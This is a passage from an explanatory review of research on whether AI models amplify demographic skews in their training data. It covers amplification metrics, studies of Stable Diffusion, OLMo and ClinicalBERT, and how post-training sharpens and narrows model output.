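| Original | Rewritten | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 3.39 | 3.19 |

Part of the benefit of rewriting the corpus remained after ordinary fine-tuning. But rewriting only the fine-tuning text, which is far smaller than the corpus, helped more. For the larger models, rewriting the corpus as well made almost no further difference. The test may overstate the benefit of rewriting in every case, because the same model produced both the rewritten training text and the altered questions.

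Thakur and colleagues changed BERT's bias scores by training the finished model on a small amount of additional text. They found passages in which the model most strongly preferred one gender, replaced words such as "he" with phrases such as "he or she", and trained the model on the result. Training on ten passages lowered its CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 54.6 and its StereoSet score from 60.3 to 59.4. With 100 passages, the scores fell to 54.5 and 58.0. Ordinary counterfactual augmentation with 100 passages lowered them less, to 56.1 and 60.0.

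Retraining also made the model less likely to prefer a meaningful word to a meaningless one. StereoSet's score for this fell from 84.2 to 80.3 with ten passages and to 78.7 with 100. In one example, the original model referred to someone "very caring and kind" as "she", and the retrained model chose "he", so the default changed but did not necessarily become balanced. If ten passages can shift a benchmark this far, an improved score is weak evidence of a broad change in how a model depicts people.

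### Counting groups instead of scoring associations

None of these retraining experiments counted the groups that appeared in a model's open-ended text. The BabyLM model would have been unsuitable for this because it learned to fill gaps rather than write stories. The Pythia and OLMo models can generate text, but the researchers tested them with benchmarks that supplied both genders in advance. Qian and colleagues propose training a model on text in which every person belongs to an under-represented group, such as women, but their aim would be to study the model's internal workings.

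The missing count matters because a stereotype can disappear without a change in how often a group appears. Suppose a model writes hospital stories with one doctor and one nurse each. The doctor is a man in 90% of the stories and the nurse is a woman in 90%, so half of the characters are women. If retraining made each role half male and half female, it would remove the stereotype, but women would still be half of the characters.

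There is good reason to expect a better corpus to change the counts for gender. Augmentation raised the female share of gendered terms in the BabyLM corpus from about a third to a half, and models learn to match such proportions in pretraining. The case is weaker for other groups, because none of the retraining experiments edited references to religion or caste, and the few edits to race had mixed results. Swapping religious labels doesn't change the customs described, so a developer would probably need to add new passages by people who know the relevant customs, which these experiments did not try.

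It is also unclear how the effect depends on model size. In the Pythia experiment the effect was stronger in the larger models, but in the OLMo experiment it was stronger in the smaller one. The two studies changed the text at different stages of training, and neither tested models larger than about 7 billion parameters or applied post-training to its retrained models.

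## Whether models are more skewed than the text they learned from

The retraining experiments show that training text is one cause of bias, but they don't show whether a model amplifies the skew in that text. Testing for amplification requires public training data, which rules out GPT-4 Turbo, the model Seth and colleagues tested. Researchers also have to decide which part of the data to count, and in one well-documented case, counting a more suitable part removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification.

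### How researchers score amplification

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual measure of how much a model amplifies the skew in its training data. They trained one system to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training photographs of cooking, but in 84% of the system's labels for new photographs, an amplification of 17 percentage points. The average was 5.0 points over all activities, and 3.6 points for a second system, which labelled objects.

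Labelling systems can amplify skew because they give each photograph the single most likely label. When a picture is unclear, they tend to pick the sex that is more common for that activity. A language model sampled at temperature 1 doesn't always pick the most likely option, so the result is weak evidence about language models. The comparison was fair, however, because the new photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. Amplification is harder to measure in generated text and images, mostly because the prompts researchers make up are not samples from the training corpus.

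Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted the measure to Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into an image. For each occupation, they calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The distance from an equal split grew from 25 points to 40, so the amplification was 15 points.

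The score can miss a large change. It is zero if women's share goes from 30% to 70%, because both are 20 points from an equal split. It can also count ordinary variation as amplification. Suppose women are 45% of the journalists in the training images, and the model shows 35% with one prompt and 55% with another. The average output matches the training data, but the two scores are 10 and 0, for an average of 5. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations that switch direction, which would raise the average here to 10. The score can also be low when a small group loses most of its share. If a religion's share falls from 4% of passages to 1% of stories, the score is only 3 points, although the share has fallen by three quarters.

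Other measures use descriptions instead of head counts. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, describe one that hides the gendered words in image captions and tests how well a classifier can still guess the person's gender. Amplification is the difference between the classifier's score on a model's captions and its score on the original captions. They also gradually replaced real training images with generated ones and found that the models trained on them did not become consistently more biased. Bias would probably have risen more steadily if generated images always exaggerated the skew in their sources.

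A bias score that rises during pretraining is not evidence of amplification either, because a model learning to copy its corpus exactly would also pick up the corpus's stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the CrowS-Pairs score of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, rose from 0.46 before training to 0.59 after 66,200 steps. The untrained model scored 0.21 on the sentences about religion, although it had learned nothing about religion. This suggests that the supposedly neutral score of 0.5 is an unreliable baseline for that category, perhaps because the paired sentences differ in length or in how common their words are.

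### Why the image generator seemed to amplify bias

Seshadri and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion because its training set, a collection of captioned web images called LAION, was public. They wrote four prompts for each of 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. For comparison, they randomly selected 500 training images for each occupation from those with captions that named it. They then used software to classify the gender of the person in each image, and dropped images classified with less than 90% confidence.

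The generated images were more skewed than the training images by an average of 12.57 points, but differences between the training captions and the prompts affected this result. The captions indicated the person's gender 59.5% of the time, while the prompts never did. Caption writers also tended to mention gender when it was unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics indicated gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

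For engineers, this explained the whole gap. Women appeared in 40% of the training images whose captions indicated gender but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't. The prompt didn't mention gender, and 10% of the generated engineers were women. Compared with the training images whose captions didn't indicate gender, the amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50|, or zero.

Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison for all the occupations. They removed captions that indicated gender and, separately, used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation closest in meaning and wording to the prompt. Selecting the closest captions also dealt with ambiguous words. Some random captions containing "president" were about the heads of companies or a cricket board, while the closest matches were mostly about national leaders, as were the generated images. The table gives the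 average amplification, in percentage points, for two versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Training captions used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those that don't indicate gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, without indications of gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The remaining gap depended on the prompt. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". It was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts. Small changes in wording could also reverse which gender was in the majority. Attorneys were mostly men in the portrait photos but mostly women in photos of an attorney "at work".

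Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, which eliminated the mismatch. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the amplification, because many captions stated the person's gender and the images matched the stated gender 98.41% of the time. For captions that left gender open, the amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures were statistically distinguishable from zero. Amplification may be higher in ordinary use, since the model had trained on these exact captions, and some contained indirect clues to gender, such as a beard.

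Stable Diffusion therefore copied its data much more closely than the first comparison suggested, though probably not perfectly. Seshadri and colleagues could not examine another possible source of bias, the separate model that interprets the prompt, because that model's training data is not public.

The result also affects which changes to the training data would help. Adding images captioned "female engineer" would raise women's share of the training images of engineers, but might do little when a prompt just says "engineer". For that, a developer would need images of women captioned simply "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting existing captions to resemble the prompts people write, which wouldn't require new images.

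### Comparing like with like in text

Writers of ordinary prose also tend to mention what is unexpected. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 stories about weddings in a region, 900 about the majority religion and 100 about the minority. If 100 of the majority stories and 80 of the minority stories name the religion in their opening line, 820 stories remain, of which 20 (2.4%) are about the minority. A model given an opening that doesn't name the religion might then write about minority weddings 2% of the time. It would seem to amplify the skew by 8 points if a researcher compared it with all the stories, but by about 0.4 points if the researcher used only the stories with similar openings.

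A fair comparison therefore needs corpus passages that match the prompt in language, type and amount of information. It should also count groups in the corpus and the output by the same rules.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made one of the most direct comparisons so far between a language model and its training text. They studied the base version of OLMo 7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female terms in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 appeared more often with female terms. They then gave the model 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and generated 50 continuations of each under four sampling settings.

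With two groups, the total variation distance from equal shares is how far women's share is from 50%. This distance averaged 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the model's output, an average amplification of 10 percentage points. Women's share was lower in the output than in the corpus for most kinds of work, by 7 points in architecture and engineering and 14 in installation and repair, but it was about 3 points higher in cleaning. Changing the sampling settings made little difference. One setting used a temperature of 1 and cut off no tokens, so sharpening during sampling can't explain the gap.

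The comparison has the same weakness as the first one for Stable Diffusion. The openings did not specify gender, but the corpus sentences included those that mentioned a "female" or "male" worker. Thaler and colleagues also counted the corpus by sentence but the output by text, and they discarded every generated text that contained both male and female terms.

That last rule can create a large skew by itself. Suppose every text mentions two people, and each has an independent 25% chance of being a woman. Both are women in 6.25% of the texts and both are men in 56.25%. Removing the mixed texts lowers women's share from 25% to 6.25/(6.25 + 56.25), or 10%, without any change in what the model wrote. Real texts often follow a single person, so the actual effect was probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

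Thaler and colleagues found that occupations with more women in the corpus also had more women in the output, and this strong correlation held across prompts and sampling settings. The base model clearly learned its occupational pattern from Dolma, but it is still unclear whether it exaggerated that pattern by 10 points, 2 points or not at all.

### A newer open model

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a later model from the same developer. Its base version leaned the opposite way from the older model. When a prompt gave a person's occupation but not their gender, the model made the person a woman more often than US labour statistics would predict for nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check. The researchers didn't compare this output with the pretraining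 corpus, so the reversal could come from different training text, the prompts or the model.

Gadhia and colleagues inspected the instruction data used in the first step of post-training. Female terms were 7.7% more common than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations in the main test appeared more often with men. After training on this data, the model's odds of making a character a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model. They conclude that neither count explains the change.

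The mismatch between prompts and data is a problem here too. The base model continued an unfinished first-person description, while the trained version received an instruction to write a story, so part of the change may come from the form of the request. The data also includes answers to all sorts of questions, so counting every mention of an engineer doesn't show who appears when a user asks for a story about one. A fairer count would include only stories whose prompts left the character's gender open.

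### Tracing food and clothing to documents

Researchers can also look for the documents from which a model learned a particular association, instead of comparing totals. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, did this for 110 cultures, also with OLMo 7B and Dolma. They asked the model to continue sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", collected 300 answers per culture on food and 300 on clothing, and extracted the items named.

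For each item and culture, the researchers searched the corpus for documents that mentioned both. A document counted as evidence of a link if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, or at least half as often if the item appeared within two sentences of the culture. They then calculated the share of all documents about the item that met this test. If the share was far higher for one culture than for the others, they classified the item as memorised for that culture, as with biryani for India.

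By this test, 46% of the distinct food items and 26% of the clothing items came from memorised links. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items. When the model assigned one culture's food or clothing to another, such as a kimono to a Korean neighbour, the item usually came from a culture with more text on the subject. These results support the data-centred view.

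However, the memorised items rarely appeared in the answers. Generic items such as chicken and jeans made up 4% of the distinct food items and 11% of the distinct clothing items, but 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. Memorised items averaged 4% of the food responses, though 42% for Mexican food, and less than 1% of the clothing responses. Almost all the generic clothing terms appeared at least 1,000 times more often in the corpus than the memorised ones.

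This could be amplification, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how often writers mention jeans when they describe what a Japanese neighbour is wearing. A faithful model would match that frequency rather than the overall frequency of "jeans". Most people in Japan wear ordinary clothes, and writers may describe them that way. The sampling settings may also have suppressed rare items, because the researchers kept only the 50 most likely tokens at each step and cut off the least likely 5% of the probability.

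Li and colleagues mention a mechanism that could make a model more skewed than its training text. They cite research in which models periodically forgot facts during pretraining and retained a fact only if it came up again soon enough. If that applies here, a model could completely forget dishes specific to a culture with little text, instead of giving them a small but proportionate share of its output. Although the training process would be the cause, more text about that culture would still be a good remedy, since it would shorten the gaps between mentions.

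### Gender preferences in neutral sentences

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, looked for gender bias in sentences meant to make equal sense with "he" and "she" and to contain no words linked to either pronoun in the corpus, such as "We appreciate that he's here". A model that had learned only gendered associations should not prefer either pronoun in these sentences.

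To find such words, they counted how often each word appeared near "she" and near "he" in the Pile, a public corpus on which several of the tested models had trained. They then had ChatGPT write sentences using 500 words with weak links to both pronouns, and removed any sentence containing a strongly linked word. They also filtered WinoBias and a similar test, Winogender. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

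The 28 models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences, and 22 preferred the male version of the example above. Stricter filtering made almost no difference for the shortest ChatGPT sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest that the behaviour "may not be a simple pretraining data effect".

Their definition of a neutral word leaves room for a simple data effect, though. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. Written with counts n, the score for a word w is

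PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he) = log [n(w, she)/n(w, he)] − log [n(she)/n(he)]

The last term subtracts the corpus's overall ratio of "she" to "he", so a word scores zero if it appears with the two pronouns in the same ratio as words in general. If the corpus has two "he"s for every "she", a word that scores zero appears twice as often near "he" as near "she". A model that copied this ratio would give the male sentence twice the probability of the female one and fail the 1.65 test. It could fail on every sentence without adding any bias. Some corpora, including the BabyLM corpus, are that skewed.

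The filter also checks each word separately, so it can miss weak links that add up. If each of five words favours "he" by 15% and their effects multiply, the combined factor is 1.15⁵, or 2.0. Phrases and subject matter may also favour one pronoun in ways that single words don't. Six people who checked samples judged 97% of the sentences neutral on average, but readers judge whether a sentence sounds natural with either pronoun, not how often each appears in a corpus.

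The corpus's overall ratio fits the results for WinoBias and Winogender, where all of the larger models favoured male pronouns by more than 40 percentage points. It fits the ChatGPT sentences less well. On the shortest of these, Pythia 12B and GPT-J favoured "she" more often than "he", by 21 and 13 percentage points respectively, although both models had trained on the Pile.

Differences between models trained on the same text are better evidence that the model itself contributes to the skew, because if two such models assign different probabilities, at least one must depart from the text. Among the Pythia models, the share of neutral results on the shortest sentences ranged from 12% to 31%. The share showed no consistent trend by model size, so the departures look more like imperfect learning than a steady exaggeration of whatever is common in the text.

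### A hospital model that contradicts its records

Soetan (2026) makes a stronger claim in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, which studies a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and hid a word. Soetan compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "agitated" and "requested" with their probabilities when the patient was described as a white man, then checked whether the same words were more or less common in the notes of patients from each racial group.

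Soetan reports 32 statistically significant effects, 21 of which went in the opposite direction from the word frequencies. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in the notes of Black patients as in those of white patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan concludes that the bias comes "predominantly" from the model and that rebalancing the data is unlikely to be enough.

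None of the 21 effects can be amplification, because they go in the opposite direction from the corpus. Some of the other 11 could be, but Soetan compared only the directions of the effects, not their sizes.

The count is also close to what chance would produce. If each of 32 independent effects had an even chance of agreeing with the corpus, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. For Black patients the split was 12 to 3, and one at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But these effects involve the same few words and sentences, so they aren't independent and the true probabilities are higher. The paper's tables list only 17 significant effects, not 32.

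The word frequencies are a poor guide to what the model could have learned from the notes. Soetan sorted the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's patient tables, but the model was trained on the text. If a note didn't mention or imply the patient's race, the model couldn't connect its wording with that race. BERT was also trained on books and Wikipedia before the hospital notes, so an association that contradicts the notes may have come from those sources.

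Some of the frequencies appear to rest on very few occurrences. Every rate listed for Black patients is a whole multiple of 1 in 13,000, which suggests a sample of about 13,000 tokens. If so, "agitated" appeared six times, or 4.62 times per 10,000 tokens, compared with 4.38 for white patients. With one fewer occurrence, the rate for Black patients would have been lower than the rate for white patients, and the model's lower probability for "agitated" with Black patients would have agreed with the corpus instead of contradicting it. Soetan acknowledges that overall word frequencies ignore context and recommends that future audits compare the model with words in similar contexts.

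## Whether the skew arises after pretraining

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its corpus. Much of post-training instead rewards it for giving highly rated answers, and a model can score well by giving the same good answer every time. Post-training could therefore turn a mild skew in a base model into an extreme one. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote almost no Muslim stories at temperature 1, had already been through post-training, and outsiders couldn't test its base model. With open models, researchers can compare the versions before and after post-training.

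### A request for a 70/30 split

A simple way to test for concentration is to tell a model which distribution to produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance. In 200 separate requests at temperature 1, GPT-4o chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time, so the instruction only affected which single answer the model gave.

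Results were similar for other targets. When told to give 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o always gave 1. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its replies. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had favourite numbers.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. On the 70/30 request, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, so B had about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of being chosen. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Temperature divides the difference, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

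### The same models before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues also compared three open base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. The five target distributions were a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and one even and two uneven splits among five numbers. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target. A model that always gave the most likely answer, or the same one of them in a tie, would score 0.54.

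| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The post-trained Qwen model collapsed completely, but all three base models also missed both of the uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Post-training didn't make every result worse, since Llama's distance from the 70/30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

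For OLMo 2, whose developer released a checkpoint from each stage, the average distance rose at every step:

- The base model scored 0.236.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it scored 0.321.
- After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, it scored 0.411.
- After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it scored 0.442.

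Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for more than 40% of the total increase. Each stage started from the previous stage's result, so these figures don't measure what any stage would have done alone.

Further training doesn't necessarily have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the Qwen assistant and was then trained on trillions more tokens that weren't instruction data. It scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

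Prompt format is another possible explanation. Jang and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples before each request, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. The post-trained models received only the request, in their usual chat format, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that this format can itself make answers more alike in story completion and other open-ended tasks.

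Jang and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the worked examples and changing only the model. They calculated how post-training had changed each of Qwen's weights, then added different proportions of that change to the base model. The average distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The same Qwen assistant scored 0.540 in its chat format, so about three quarters of the increase came from the weights and the rest from the prompt. For OLMo 2, the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the increase at that stage.

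### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

GPT-4o came much closer to the target distribution when it could describe the whole distribution in one reply. Its average distance from the target was 0.03 whether it listed 20 examples or stated the probabilities, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one answer at a time. The difference is less impressive because the prompts stated the target and the model only had to repeat it.

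A second test used 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, with prompts that didn't reveal the answers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 invented people, each with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers were 0.46 away from those of real respondents. When they instead asked GPT-4o in a single request to estimate how the public had answered, its estimate was 0.22 away. In a smaller test, they asked the same invented person the same question 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed.

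The model therefore still held information after post-training that its one-at-a-time answers didn't reflect. A prompting method called verbalized sampling uses this information. So a group's absence from a model's stories is poor evidence that the group is absent from the corpus.

However, most of these targets were letters and numbers. The survey test involved social groups, but the researchers chose the groups and measured opinions. An open-ended request for a wedding story also sets no target. The experiments make it plausible that post-training would greatly exaggerate an 80/20 split between religions, but none of them tested such a split.

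### How a taste for familiar text could sharpen the output

Zhang and colleagues propose that the skew starts with the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. To test whether this affects ratings, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

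Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, p(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text. The formula omits a noise term that doesn't affect the result. The estimated value of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

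Training then looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved, and β is the strength of the penalty. The two sums combine into

β Σ q(y) ln[p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / q(y)]

The inequality that proves pretraining favours matching the corpus also applies here. It shows that this expression is largest when q(y) is proportional to p(y) e^(r(y)/β). Among equally useful answers, u(y) is the same for all, so e^(r(y)/β) is proportional to p(y) raised to the power α/β. The best solution is therefore

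q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α is positive, the power is above one and training sharpens the base model's distribution. Sampling at a low temperature has the same mathematical effect, but training builds the sharpening into the weights, so it remains at temperature 1.

Suppose α is twice β, which makes the power 3, and suppose for now that each religion has a single wedding story.

| Base model, majority / minority | After sharpening |
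|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 98% / 2% |
| 61% / 39% | 80% / 20% |
| 60% / 40% | 77% / 23% |

In the first row, 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.2³ is 0.008, so the minority's share is 0.008/0.520, or 1.5%. For the minority to appear in 20% of the finished model's stories, it would have to appear in about 39% of the base model's.

A more diverse corpus would still help in this example, but much less than the strict data-centred view implies. If it raised the minority's share in the base model from 4% to 20%, the share in the finished model would rise from less than 0.01% to 1.5%. The stories would look like the product of a winner-take-all rule, even though training had only raised probabilities to a power.

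The real power could be much smaller than 3. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, α has to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer, which reduces it from 0.57 to about 0.001 for a 600-token story. The power would then be about 1.01 with a β of 0.1, or about 1.95 with a β of 0.001, assuming the rewards are on the same scale. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters' tastes push towards sharpening, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is on long stories.

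### Why a stock story can beat a varied group

The table treats each group as a single answer, but the formula applies to whole texts, and a group can appear in many different texts. The number of different texts can matter more than the group's total share.

Suppose a base model gives two religions equal shares. The first always appears in the same stock wedding story, which has a probability of 0.5. The second appears in ten different stories, each with a probability of 0.05. If each story's probability is raised to the power of 3, the first religion's weight is 0.5³, or 0.125, and the second's is 10 × 0.05³, or 0.00125. The stock story now has 100 times the weight of the other ten combined, although the base model had no skew between the religions.

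Sharpening favours the group with the most stereotyped presentation, which isn't always the largest one. If the majority has 80% of the probability spread evenly over ten stories, and the minority has 20% in a single story, sharpening raises the minority's share to about 61%.

These examples are also illustrations. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible stories, and nobody has measured how concentrated that probability is for different religions. Still, the effect could complicate attempts to diversify a corpus. Replacing repetitive passages about a minority with varied ones would improve its portrayal, but could also make the minority appear less often in the finished model's output if stories about the majority stayed repetitive.

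### The view that the optimiser causes the collapse

Other researchers blame the training objective rather than the raters. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. An accurate reward model would score that answer slightly higher, and a model trained only to maximise average reward would then give it every time, ignoring the other 49% of raters.

The KL penalty prevents this, but it ties the trained model to the reference model. If the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, the trained model will too, even if many raters prefer that answer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse". They show that a broad family of alternative penalties has the same problem, and that stopping training early reduces the bias without removing it.

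In their experiments, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of two randomly generated answers. They suspect that length was partly responsible, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities and so tends to be far lower. The lopsided figures are therefore weak evidence that the model strongly favoured one kind of content.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the same best solution to compare any two answers, A and B:

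ln[q(A)/q(B)] = ln[p(A)/p(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so reinforcement learning with this penalty leaves the base model's split unchanged for any value of β.

But a small difference in reward can have a very large effect. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. With a β of 0.05, the same difference multiplies them by 7.4. If the reward model favoured majority weddings by that much, an 80/20 split would become about 97/3. Minority weddings would make up about 65% of the stories if it favoured them instead.

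The direction of the skew therefore depends on what the reward model favours. A preference for typical text always favours whatever was already likely, but raters or company guidelines may also favour groups that are underrepresented in the corpus. This might explain why most of the fictional American CEOs generated by six recent models were women, since amplifying the pattern in a corpus where most CEOs are men would have had the opposite effect. However, nobody has traced that result to a reward model.

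*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective. Maximising the average reward does not encourage a model to cover several good outcomes, so the KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse without removing it, and needs careful tuning.

Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so neither raters' taste nor the reinforcement learning objective explains why the model became so much worse. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so an ideal model would match the proportions in its instruction data. If the example answers in that data were narrow, the model's output would be narrow too, even without any sharpening of those proportions.

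### Which stage narrows the output

Whether the skew arises after pretraining depends partly on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied three versions of OLMo 3 built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. It measured how much the meaning varied among 16 generated answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and code.

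The Think version learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Instruct's first figure is also relative to the base model, so it includes the effect of Think's fine-tuning.

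| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning the Instruct model recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that fine-tuning the Think model had removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the broader data, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may itself restore some diversity. DPO then removed much of what Instruct had regained but had little effect on Think, which had little diversity left.

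RL-Zero's result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably narrow everything a model writes. Its stories were about as varied as the base model's, but no better, because its training didn't reward creative writing. Reinforcement learning can still have a large effect on the tasks it rewards. On a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage alone reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

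Some of the lost variety was of no use to users. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one programming test, 38% of the drop remained, since the base model's variety had come largely from mistakes. The loss is harder to assess in the stories. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Yet an AI judge preferred the later models' stories more than 97% of the time, so a developer who judged stories one at a time would see an improvement and miss the loss of variety.

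Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1, so their baseline output was already sharpened. They also measured differences in meaning rather than counting the groups that appeared. Sixteen wedding stories could have quite different plots and still all show the same religion.

### Tracing stock stories to their documents

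Elias, a lighthouse keeper, is a recurring character in AI-written fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompts were as simple as "Write a story." Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and 51.2% contained "lighthouse".

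Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in 2,700 recent novels and in the public training data of OLMo 3. The table gives their frequency per million words.

| Word | AI-written stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The words were so rare in the pretraining corpus that a model copying its proportions would have used them less often. The two names were much more common in the post-training data, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. The proportion was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

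The figures of 3.9% and 88.3% aren't directly comparable, so the increase isn't clear evidence of extreme amplification. Many of the post-training stories were fan fiction about characters from games and cartoons, often written for much more specific requests. The 11 words may be far more common in answers to a bare request for a story, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't count those answers separately. They also combined the output of four models but had training data for only one.

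The stock-story effect could account for part of the increase. If the other 96% of stories differ greatly from one another, a small cluster of similar ones can become the most common kind after sharpening. Another possible explanation, which Hamilton and Mimno suggest but haven't tested, is that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice.

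Their study didn't record the characters' sex, religion or ethnicity. But a model that keeps writing about the same character also repeats that character's identity, so one that defaults to Elias will keep writing about a man. If a few thousand post-training stories can create such a default, adding millions of varied novels to the pretraining corpus might not remove it.

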